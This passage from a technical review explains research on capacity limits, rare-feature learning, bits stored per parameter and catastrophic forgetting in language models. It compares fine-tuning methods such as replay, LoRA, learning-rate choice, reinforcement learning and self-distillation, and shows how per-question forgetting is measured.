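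The cutoff is so sharp partly because every input in this model contains all the features at once. Overlapping directions would therefore gain nothing, and the network either keeps a feature or loses it. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this is a model without superposition. Most features of real text are rare, so a language model can soften the cutoff by letting directions overlap.

### Why rare lessons fade

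The ranking describes the best possible end state, which a network still has to reach by gradient descent. A rare task may go hundreds of steps between appearances, while updates from common tasks keep changing the same weights.

Huang and colleagues show that the pull of the common tasks depends on how much of their signal the network has yet to capture. Call that uncaptured amount δ. The size of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most

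2√(λδ),

where λ is the utility of their strongest feature. A wide network can capture nearly everything in the common tasks, so δ shrinks toward zero and their updates fade. Whatever the network picked up from the last rare example is then still there when the next one arrives. In a narrow network δ stays large, because some of the common signal never fits, and the common tasks go on pulling at every weight they can use.

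A single neuron can quickly lose what it learned from a rare example. Suppose the neuron points almost exactly in the direction the common task needs, and one example of a rare task tilts it slightly toward the direction that the rare task needs. Each step on the common task then multiplies the tilt by 1 − 2η, where η is the step size, so about e^(−2ηG) of the tilt remains after G steps. With η = 0.01, 13% remains after 100 steps and 0.03% after 400.

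A rare feature can stay in the network only if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature. In the worked example with the rare task at 5%, the weakest common feature at width 4 has a utility of 0.059, so it displaces the rare feature, which has a utility of 0.050. At width 5, the weakest common feature would have a utility of 0.038, so the rare feature displaces it.

To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, keeping the task's overall frequency the same. Wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it at the next such batch, while narrow networks lost almost all of it each time.

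When tasks compete for a network's capacity, learning one can overwrite another, even if the tasks are mixed throughout training. A small network may repeatedly learn a rare task and lose it. When tasks are trained one after another, however, even a network with spare capacity can lose an earlier one.

### A test in language models

Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo, a family of language models whose training data and code are public. They trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and mixed in examples of two invented tasks.

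Both tasks use 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, each with a secret number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by one of two label tokens, which shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. A training example might read "address analyze pony", where "pony" means yes. In modular addition, the third token's number is the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. The secret numbers can't be inferred from the rest of the training text. The researchers held back half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a model that only memorized its training examples would fail the test.

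The injected examples ranged in frequency from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly from a thousand per batch of text to one every ten batches. Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. When each batch contained about ten or more comparison examples, models that were equally good at ordinary text were about equally good at comparison, whatever their size, though larger models reached each level sooner. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving at comparison one after another, each at a different level of error, while the larger ones kept learning.

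Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models that were trained on it relatively often went from memorizing the training examples to solving new ones, a delayed jump known as grokking.

The researchers also checked that the models had learned the structure of the tasks. In a model that could do comparisons, they found a single direction in an early layer that encoded the order of the 100 tokens. Changing a token's position along that direction changed the model's answer as predicted 96% of the time. Larger models and models that had seen more examples developed this ordering sooner. As in the simple networks, giving a model 100 examples every 100 batches produced worse results than giving it one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

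The last test measured gradient interference. For the first-layer neurons that mattered most for comparison, the researchers calculated the cosine of the angle between the update that would help with comparison and the update that came from ordinary text. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and was almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02.

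These numbers support the theory less directly than the learning results do. A positive cosine means that ordinary text was, on average, pushing the small model slightly toward the comparison task, which would do no harm. The harm would come from large swings between batches, which the researchers attribute to chance collisions. But chance collisions also shrink automatically as models grow, because random directions overlap less in a larger space. A neuron receives 2,048 inputs in the 1-billion-parameter model and 192 in the 20-million-parameter model. If the researchers compared equal numbers of neurons, that difference alone would shrink the swings about threefold, and the measured drop was between fourfold and fivefold. A cosine also depends only on the direction of an update, so it can't show that the common tasks' gradients had faded in size.

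Huang and colleagues present their account as one part of why larger models learn more, alongside differences in what a model can represent and how much data it needs. They didn't test very large models or models trained for unusually long. They injected tasks at frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from its ordinary training text, so much rarer tasks might behave differently. They also suggest that when a model fails at a particular task, adding more examples may be cheaper than building a larger model. That fits the worked example, where tripling the rare task's share helped as much as adding two units, but made the model somewhat worse at the common task.

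### How many bits does a parameter hold?

Researchers estimate the capacity of a whole network by training it on facts that no rule could predict and calculating how much information it must have stored to get them right. For instance, if the answer to a question is one of 16,384 equally likely names, each correct answer takes 14 bits.

For factual knowledge, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a limit of 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. *How much can language models memorize?* reports about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only 0.78 bits per parameter, using random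 labels and another set of small models. In that experiment, as in earlier ones, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. But the number of bits per parameter varies more than fourfold between studies, so none of these figures can be assumed to apply to all networks.

Some of the variation comes from training. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that models in the 2024 experiments reached 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. For their own study, the researchers searched for the smallest one-layer version of the transformer, the standard design for language models, that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly, using careful tuning and up to 40,000 passes through the data.

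Their main result seems to contradict the idea that a network can store a fixed number of bits per parameter. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For large datasets, each extra unit of width allowed about 44% more facts, and a width of about 19 was enough for 49,920 facts.

The explanation is that the researchers had not counted the parameters in the model's embedding table, which stores the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Each entity in their data had its own row in the table, so more facts meant more entities and a longer table, until it held 99% of all the parameters. When the researchers included those parameters, capacity leveled off at between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

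Another of their experiments suggests that it makes little difference where the parameters are. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which made the table 48 times shorter. The rest of the network had to grow to make up for this, and the width needed rose from 6 to 45. The information in the dataset came to about 2.2 bits per total parameter with 9,216 entities and 1.8 with 96.

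Networks need less capacity to store facts that follow from one another. Basareh and colleagues included relations that hold in both directions, such as "sibling of", and relations made of two steps, such as "grandmother of". With 360 facts or more, models needed less width for these than for random facts. The saving disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the batch size. A poorly trained network can therefore seem to have reached its capacity because it stores facts separately that a better-trained network would derive from others.

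### Are large models full?

No large model can memorize all of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 4-billion-parameter OLMo model could store about 14 billion bits. Storing even one bit from each of 210 billion tokens would require about fifteen times that capacity. The model must therefore keep general patterns and only some of the details.

Lacking the capacity to store every detail can even help a network generalize. In *How much can language models memorize?*, models memorized until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew beyond that point, they stored less about individual examples and began to generalize.

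When a network lacks capacity, rare facts are the most likely to be left out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between size and knowledge to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from the facts they know. It cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing everything in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. That figure may be too high, since Basareh and colleagues argue that the models used to produce it had too little training and tuning.

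None of these experiments measured how close a deployed model is to its limit. The laboratory figures come from facts that a model saw hundreds or thousands of times, and many facts in ordinary text appear far less often. A large model probably stores much less about these rarer facts than its parameter count would allow, because it hasn't seen them often enough.

In the ranking that Huang and colleagues derived, a network of any width has some feature just below the cutoff if its training mixture is rich enough, so it may be misleading to think of a network as "full". A larger network moves the cutoff down to features that matter less to the training loss, though these can still matter a great deal to some users.

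Later training usually adds little information compared with what a network can store. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 200 words each. Even if the model memorized all 2 million words at a generous 10 bits per word, that would take 20 million bits, about 0.14% of the 14 billion it could store at 2 bits per parameter. If the model becomes noticeably worse at mathematics, lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason. This argument is weaker for a small model trained on a large new body of text. Huang and colleagues cite work by Marek and colleagues in which models forgot earlier tasks when they had little capacity left.

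## Why does training on a new task damage an old one?

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit additions that include a 1 until it answered them all correctly, then trained it only on the 17 that include a 2. After one pass through the second set, the network began making errors on the first. By the time it had learned the second set, it could no longer answer the first set correctly. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, also got worse at first.

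The two sets of sums don't contradict each other, so conflicting demands can't explain the result. A lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause, since 32 different sums are few for even a small network to store. Transformers can fail in the same way. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a two-million-parameter language model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. As the model learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

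### What one update does to the old loss

The dot product of the two gradients is only a first approximation of how a step on task B changes the loss on task A. A better one includes curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move:

change in A's loss ≈ −η (g_A · g_B) + ½ η² (g_Bᵀ H_A g_B).

H_A is a matrix that describes the curvature of A's loss. The second bracket is that curvature in the direction of B's gradient, multiplied by the gradient's squared length.

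Once a network has fully learned task A, its weights are at a minimum of A's loss, where the slope g_A is zero and the first term vanishes. Curvature can't be negative at a minimum, so to this approximation a training step on B either raises A's loss or leaves it unchanged. How much it rises depends on how sharply A's loss curves in the direction of that step.

Suppose a network has two weights, the step size is 0.1, and A's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. The table compares three possible gradients for B. The last column gives the progress on B estimated from the slope of B's loss alone, which is the step size times the gradient's squared length.

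| B's gradient | Rise in A's loss | Fall in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | ½ × 0.01 × (10 + 0.1) = 0.0505 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | ½ × 0.01 × 10 = 0.0500 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | ½ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005 | 0.1 |

With the gradient (1, 1), the first weight causes 99% of the damage to the old task but provides half of the progress on the new one. A method that kept the first weight fixed would make half as much progress and do 1% as much damage.

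Damage also grows faster than the number of steps. After one step, the network has left the low point of A's loss, so g_A is no longer zero and gradient interference adds to the harm. Ten steps with the gradient (1, 1) move each weight ten times as far as one step but raise A's loss a hundred times as much, by 5.05.

The formula is accurate only for small movements, and fine-tuning a real model takes many steps. Experiments still support two of its implications. One is that the direction the weights move affects forgetting more than the distance does. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, used several definitions of distance to measure how far their language models' weights moved during fine-tuning. None of these measures separated the runs with catastrophic forgetting from those without it.

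The other is that a model should forget less if its loss curves less to begin with. High learning rates tend to steer training away from sharply curved regions. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models pretrained with a higher peak learning rate forgot less when they later learned to write code, even when the higher rate made the pretrained model itself slightly worse. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reports that the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining increases sharpness, defined as the largest curvature in any direction, and makes the model forget more during fine-tuning.

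### Penalties on important weights

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which makes important weights harder to change. After the network has learned task A, the method records each weight's value w*ᵢ and estimates its importance Fᵢ from how strongly the network's output probabilities on A respond to it. Training on B then minimizes

loss on B + (λ/2) × the sum over all weights of Fᵢ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)².

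Near a low point of A's loss, Fᵢ approximates the curvature, so in the two-weight example the penalty would be a hundred times as large for a change to the first weight as for an equal change to the second.

If B requires a change to the first weight, this protection makes the network learn B slowly or not at all. Estimating the importances also requires data from A, and the method must store two extra numbers for every weight. The estimate treats each weight separately, so it misses cases where changing two weights together is harmless but changing either one alone would do damage.

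A penalty that treats all weights as equally important takes less computation but seems to do little to protect old abilities. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of questions that ask for a clinical score or dose based on a patient's notes. They measured general ability as average accuracy at following instructions, solving school mathematics problems and writing code. At the higher of two learning rates, the models averaged 38.1% on the general tests after ordinary fine-tuning and only 39.5% with an equal penalty on all weights. A stronger penalty might have preserved more general ability while further limiting what the models learned from MedCalc.

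### Replay

Replay puts task A's gradient back into the updates. In the example, one step with the gradient (1, 1) moves both weights from 0 to −0.1, where A's gradient is (−1, −0.01). A step on A with the same step size returns the first weight to 0 but moves the second only to −0.099. That removes 99% of the damage and keeps almost all of the change to the second weight. The repair is this complete only because the step size happens to suit the curvature. Even without that match, replay has an advantage over penalties because no one has to estimate which weights matter, since the old examples produce the largest gradients where the damage is greatest.

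Mixing old data into the training requires extra computation and access to that data, which developers of open models often do not release. A language model can generate a substitute. Before each new task, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of their small model, used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into the training. The model learned all four tasks and forgot none of them.

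They also tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Given nothing but the marker that opens a document, the model wrote passages like those in its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract or a few lines of Python. The researchers used these passages while teaching it Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They penalized the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the new one π, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved:

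KL(π₀ ‖ π) = the sum over outputs y of π₀(y) ln[π₀(y) / π(y)].

This almost entirely prevented the model from losing general knowledge, and so did applying the same KL penalty to another model's public pretraining data. Ordinary training on that public data caused more forgetting than using no replay at all, probably because the data was itself new to the model. The KL penalty only discourages the model from changing its predictions on that text, whereas ordinary training makes it learn the text.

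However, replay can't add capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two copies of a six-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then trained both further on Spanish. With the KL penalty, the first copy improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little spare capacity, and every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse.

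### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 correction to it has only 131,072 trainable numbers. Training the correction can therefore change the model in far fewer ways than training all the weights, and it needs much less memory.

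Restricting weight updates to fewer directions does not necessarily protect the old task. In the two-weight example, a method that could move the weights only along (0, 1) would do almost no damage, but one restricted to (1, 1) would do the full damage. LoRA restricts the directions of updates, but it does not select directions in which the old loss is flat.

The results are correspondingly mixed. In Lin and colleagues' experiment at the higher learning rate, two Qwen models kept far more general ability with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning (57% against 33% for one, and 76% against 54% for the other). But with LoRA they scored only 17% and 24% on the clinical questions, compared with 55% and 58% with ordinary fine-tuning. A third model, Gemma, did worse with LoRA on both measures. Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning when they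 trained a general language model on mathematical text. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning, but both teams compared the methods at the same rates, so part of its poor learning may be due to the choice of rate.

### Smaller learning rates

In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the learning rate (η above) made more difference than any of these methods. After ordinary fine-tuning at a rate of 0.000001, the three models averaged 53.4% on the clinical questions and 69.2% on the general tests. At five times that rate, their clinical average was about 2 points higher, at 55.8%, but their general average was 31 points lower, at 38.1%. Many earlier studies that reported severe forgetting had used the higher rate or four times that rate, so Lin and colleagues argue that at least some of the damage came from the training settings.

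The two-weight example doesn't make clear why smaller steps help. If B's gradient stayed the same, twice as many steps of half the size would take the weights to the same place and do the same damage. Smaller steps must therefore take the weights somewhere else, and there are at least two reasons why they would.

First, larger steps make less progress on the new task per unit of distance. If B's loss has curvature κ along its gradient, a step with learning rate η achieves only a fraction 1 − ηκ/2 of the progress that the slope predicts. If κ is 10, the fraction is 95% for η = 0.01 and 50% for η = 0.1, so the larger steps must cover nearly twice the distance to reach the same loss. Rofin and colleagues observed this pattern in language models. As they lengthened a step, the change in the model's internal representations grew roughly in proportion, while the improvement in the loss tailed off.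 Among models with the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained with higher learning rates had drifted further from the original and did worse on six general tests.

The second reason is noise. Each batch is a random sample of the data, so each update has a random part that contributes nothing to the task on average. Over n steps at learning rate η, these random parts partly cancel, and the squared distance they move the weights grows with nη². If nη, the total travel, stays the same, that squared distance is proportional to η. Ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate should therefore do about a tenth of this kind of damage.

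That leaves the damage that comes from learning the task itself, which smaller steps can't remove. Lin and colleagues derived an upper limit on forgetting with the same two parts. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task and a step size λ, old performance worsens by no more than

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ.

Only the second part shrinks with the step size. Accordingly, Marek and colleagues found that below a certain learning rate, lowering it further only increased the number of steps in proportion. When they added replay, they could use a high learning rate and finish much sooner without the usual forgetting. In some of the experiments by Lin and colleagues, small learning rates also left the model noticeably worse at the new task.

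### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In supervised fine-tuning, a model usually learns from answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it learns from answers it has just generated, which are called on-policy data. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), and combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). The supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a larger model. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and favors those that score above the group's average.

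The table gives the change in percentage points on the new task, followed by the average change on tasks the model wasn't trained on, including mathematics and safety tests.

| Model and new task | Supervised: new, other | Reinforcement: new, other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +25.2, −27.8 | +18.4, −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +11.1, −38.5 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +60.4, +0.5 |
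| Qwen 7B, IFEval | +24.2, −5.6 | +17.0, −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | +9.4, −14.6 | +8.4, −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4, −29.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found the same contrast in a model that controls a robot. When trained on one task after another, the model forgot little with reinforcement learning but forgot catastrophically with supervised fine-tuning.

The source of the training answers can affect how much a model changes. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time, correctly in one style 40% of the time, and correctly in another style 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct styles, so it tends to keep their ratio at four to one. If the error rate falls to 2%, the model uses the two styles 78.4% and 19.6% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original model is 1.27. Now suppose a human demonstrator always uses the rarer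 style. Supervised fine-tuning on those demonstrations might also reduce the error rate to 2%, but leave the model using its original preferred style 1% of the time and the demonstrator's style 97% of the time. The KL divergence is then 2.86. The two models are equally accurate, but the second has diverged more than twice as far from the original because it learned the demonstrator's style.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved that when answers are either right or wrong, reinforcement learning converges to the perfectly accurate model closest to the original in KL divergence. The proof relies on assumptions that real networks only approximate.

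Unlikely tokens also produce larger updates. When a model learns to predict a token to which it gave probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99, and one with a probability of 95% gets 0.05. A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it gives a high probability, while answers from another source can contain many unlikely ones. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of unlikely tokens by giving them less weight in supervised fine-tuning. At the higher learning rate, this raised the models' average on the general tests from 38% to 50% and lowered their score on the clinical questions by about 1.7 points.

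Both teams checked whether other differences between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could be responsible. Reinforcement learning also uses wrong answers, training the model to make them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy methods, and only the on-policy methods caused little forgetting, whether or not they used wrong answers. Many versions of reinforcement learning also penalize KL divergence from the starting model. Chen and colleagues removed this penalty and found about the same amount of forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

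On-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting. In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new behavior was far enough from anything the model already did.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a law that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, whatever the training method. If this law holds, a developer could estimate the damage to old capabilities without testing any of them.

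They tested the law on a task called ParityMNIST, in which a small network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and is correct if it outputs any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task and on recognizing items of clothing, with 500 pictures for each. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes.

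Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity. One version of supervised fine-tuning labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. The team trained each version with many settings and recorded about 500 models per method. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results from all methods fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the change in the weights accounted for at most 58%, even when each weight's change was scaled by its importance to the old task.

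The most persuasive test changed only the labels used for supervised fine-tuning. For each picture, the researchers calculated the fully accurate answer distribution closest to the network's existing one and drew labels from it. If KL divergence determines forgetting, training on these "oracle" labels should cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and it did. Networks fine-tuned on answers from a reinforcement-learning network also forgot no more than that network had. On-policy sampling is therefore one way to keep the change in a network's outputs small, but well-chosen off-policy data can work as well or better.

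The fit was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71. Chen and colleagues then measured the relationship in their own experiments and reported a Pearson correlation of 0.52, equivalent to an R² of 0.27. The two R² values are only roughly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, while a Pearson correlation measures how closely data follow a straight line.

The two experiments also differ in design. The 0.96 comes from one small network, one new task and one old task, with hundreds of models at different stages of training. The 0.52 comes from 18 finished models that combine two language models, three training methods and three new tasks. KL divergence has a very different scale on each of these tasks. On Countdown, reinforcement learning gave the Llama model a divergence of 70.6 with no loss of other abilities. On MMLU, supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen model's own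 answers gave a divergence of only 3.0, and the model lost 14 points elsewhere. Calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both Countdown and MMLU.

Those higher correlations, based on six models each, mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the model's own correct answers and one on a larger model's. In four of the six comparisons, the version with the higher KL divergence forgot less. In their data, then, KL divergence explains why reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning, but it poorly predicts which supervised run will cause more forgetting. Similarly, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL divergence tracked forgetting in models trained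 with evolution strategies, a method based on random changes to the weights, but not in models trained with GRPO.

If the curvature argument is right, the law should fail when the two tasks depend on different weights. For small changes, KL divergence is a curvature formula that counts each direction by how much it affects the outputs on the inputs used for the measurement. If the new task's outputs depend mainly on the second weight in the example and the old task's on the first, a damaging change to the first weight will hardly show up in a measurement on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point with a proof: KL divergence on the old task's inputs limits how much a model can forget, but keeping it low on the new task's inputs helps only if the two sets of inputs are similar enough. ParityMNIST and the clothing pictures share one small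 network and one set of output units, which probably makes the new task an unusually good guide to the old one.

### Self-distillation and well-tuned supervised training

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many tasks have only worked examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning, which uses such examples to train a model on-policy, meaning on answers it generates itself. The model answers a question, and a slowly updated copy of the model, with the worked example in its prompt, acts as the teacher. At each token of the answer, training moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's. In the paper's tests, models trained this way learned new tasks better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and forgot much less.

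*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a related method, self-distillation, balanced learning and forgetting better than the reinforcement learning method GRPO on a set of programming problems. Ordinary supervised training on the same teacher's answers caused more forgetting.

However, if the teacher's prompt leads it to prefer one correct answer over another, it pulls the model away from its original mix of correct answers, as the human demonstrator did in the example above. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the extra KL divergence this causes and predicts more forgetting if the KL law holds. *iSDFT* (2026) cites experiments in which self-distillation increased forgetting, even though the model was learning from its own answers.

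In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers to MMLU questions. This is puzzling because a model's own answers, with the wrong ones removed, are the closest fully accurate target in KL divergence, so training on them should have done little harm. The model moved well beyond what that target required, ending at a KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 after reinforcement learning. The researchers had generated at most five answers per question, all before training began, and used a fairly high learning rate. The model may have learned those particular answers too strongly. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of the forgetting.

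If overshooting is the problem, a lower learning rate should also help. Chen and colleagues tried one on their smaller models, and it reduced forgetting but left the models worse at the new task. Joshi and colleagues searched more widely, varying the batch size as well as the learning rate. They repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on MMLU. One of their supervised runs learned as much as reinforcement learning had, with almost no loss of other abilities. In another comparison, where a model was taught to use software tools, a gentler run scored 1.03 points lower than the best run on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old tasks.

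They then chose the settings for each method by the sum of its gain on the new task and its change on the old ones. On chemistry questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On questions from the US bar exam, self-distillation was clearly better, gaining 26.7 and losing 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates, which helps anyone who can't do dozens of trial runs. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the learning rate in experiments that trained one model to imitate another. The rate affected forgetting much more than the source of the answers did, and at equal rates off-policy training usually caused slightly less forgetting.

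These results weaken the claim that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting. In their language model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues never used a learning rate below 0.00001 for supervised fine-tuning, which is ten times the rate that worked well for Lin and colleagues. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation either, because they tried 15 rates over a wide range on ParityMNIST, and supervised fine-tuning on arbitrary labels still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. A network that must label every even digit 0 has to change a great deal, even at a low learning rate.

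Most of the losses Joshi and colleagues measured were on tests that require the model to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a refusal. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense stayed comparatively stable. The models may have kept much of their knowledge but become worse at producing it in the required form.

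## How much do language models lose in later training, and is it erased?

A model can forget a lot without its average score changing. If it scores 70% on a test before and after further training, it may have kept all its correct answers, or it may have lost a fifth of them and learned as many new ones. In the second case, anyone who needed the lost answers is worse off, since learning about one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

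### Counting individual answers

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers to each question before and after post-training. It measures forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting, so accuracy can change little even when both are large.

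On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are only luck. A model may guess right the first time and wrong the second without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Random picks produce one lucky answer for every k − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy a is right by luck on (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. The share that luck alone should turn from right to wrong is then

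(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. Chance accounts for 0.20/3 × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. (The paper's text gives about 6, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The formula for gains due to chance also gives 2 points, so the correction lowers the shares of losses and gains equally.

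The correction is probably too small. It treats questions that the model first guessed at as no more likely than others to be wrong after training, but hard questions tend to stay hard. For example, a model that knows the same 60% of the answers before and after training, and guesses the rest, would score 70% both times. Its correct guesses before training make up 10% of the questions. It would get three-quarters of those wrong the second time, so 7.5% of the questions would seem lost. The correction removes only 3 of those 7.5 percentage points.

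Real models appear to be less erratic than that, perhaps because they repeat their wrong guesses. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model made by training QwQ a little further, hardly differs from QwQ in ability, but on the corrected measure it still lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. A loss of one or two percentage points in a strong model is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. Weaker models guess more, so it should take a larger loss to count as evidence that they have forgotten something.

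Averaging over several tests hides losses too. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and checked the 14 resulting models on nine unrelated tests, which made 126 comparisons. Scores rose by at least 3 points in 55 of them and fell by at least 3 points in 30. Thirteen of the 14 models had become clearly worse on at least one test, though most would look fine on average. A Qwen model trained on medical questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on school mathematics problems.

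### Losses by stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after some stage of training. They used 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks covering close to 100 subjects. The table shows results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as percentages of questions after the correction for guessing. Instruction tuning trains a text predictor to follow requests, and reasoning training teaches a model to write out long solutions before answering.

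| Training | Resulting model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
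| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

After instruction tuning or broad reasoning training, these models went from right to wrong on roughly a tenth of the questions and from wrong to right on at least as many. Most earlier studies had led people to expect much more forgetting. Many of those studies trained models on a series of narrow tasks, and the largest losses in the table also follow narrow training.

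Some of those large losses are failures to answer in the required form. When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found code-trained models putting the answer inside a Python program, or giving a number instead of the required option letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4% of the questions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Qwen2.5-Coder and the other base models saw worked examples in their prompts that taught them the answer format. Without such examples, models given more pretraining on one subject appeared to forget far more.

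The losses also vary by subject. The next table gives the share lost, then the share gained, for instruction tuning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and for reasoning training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Kind of question | Qwen2.5 32B, instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 15.2, 3.0 | 29.0, 2.8 |
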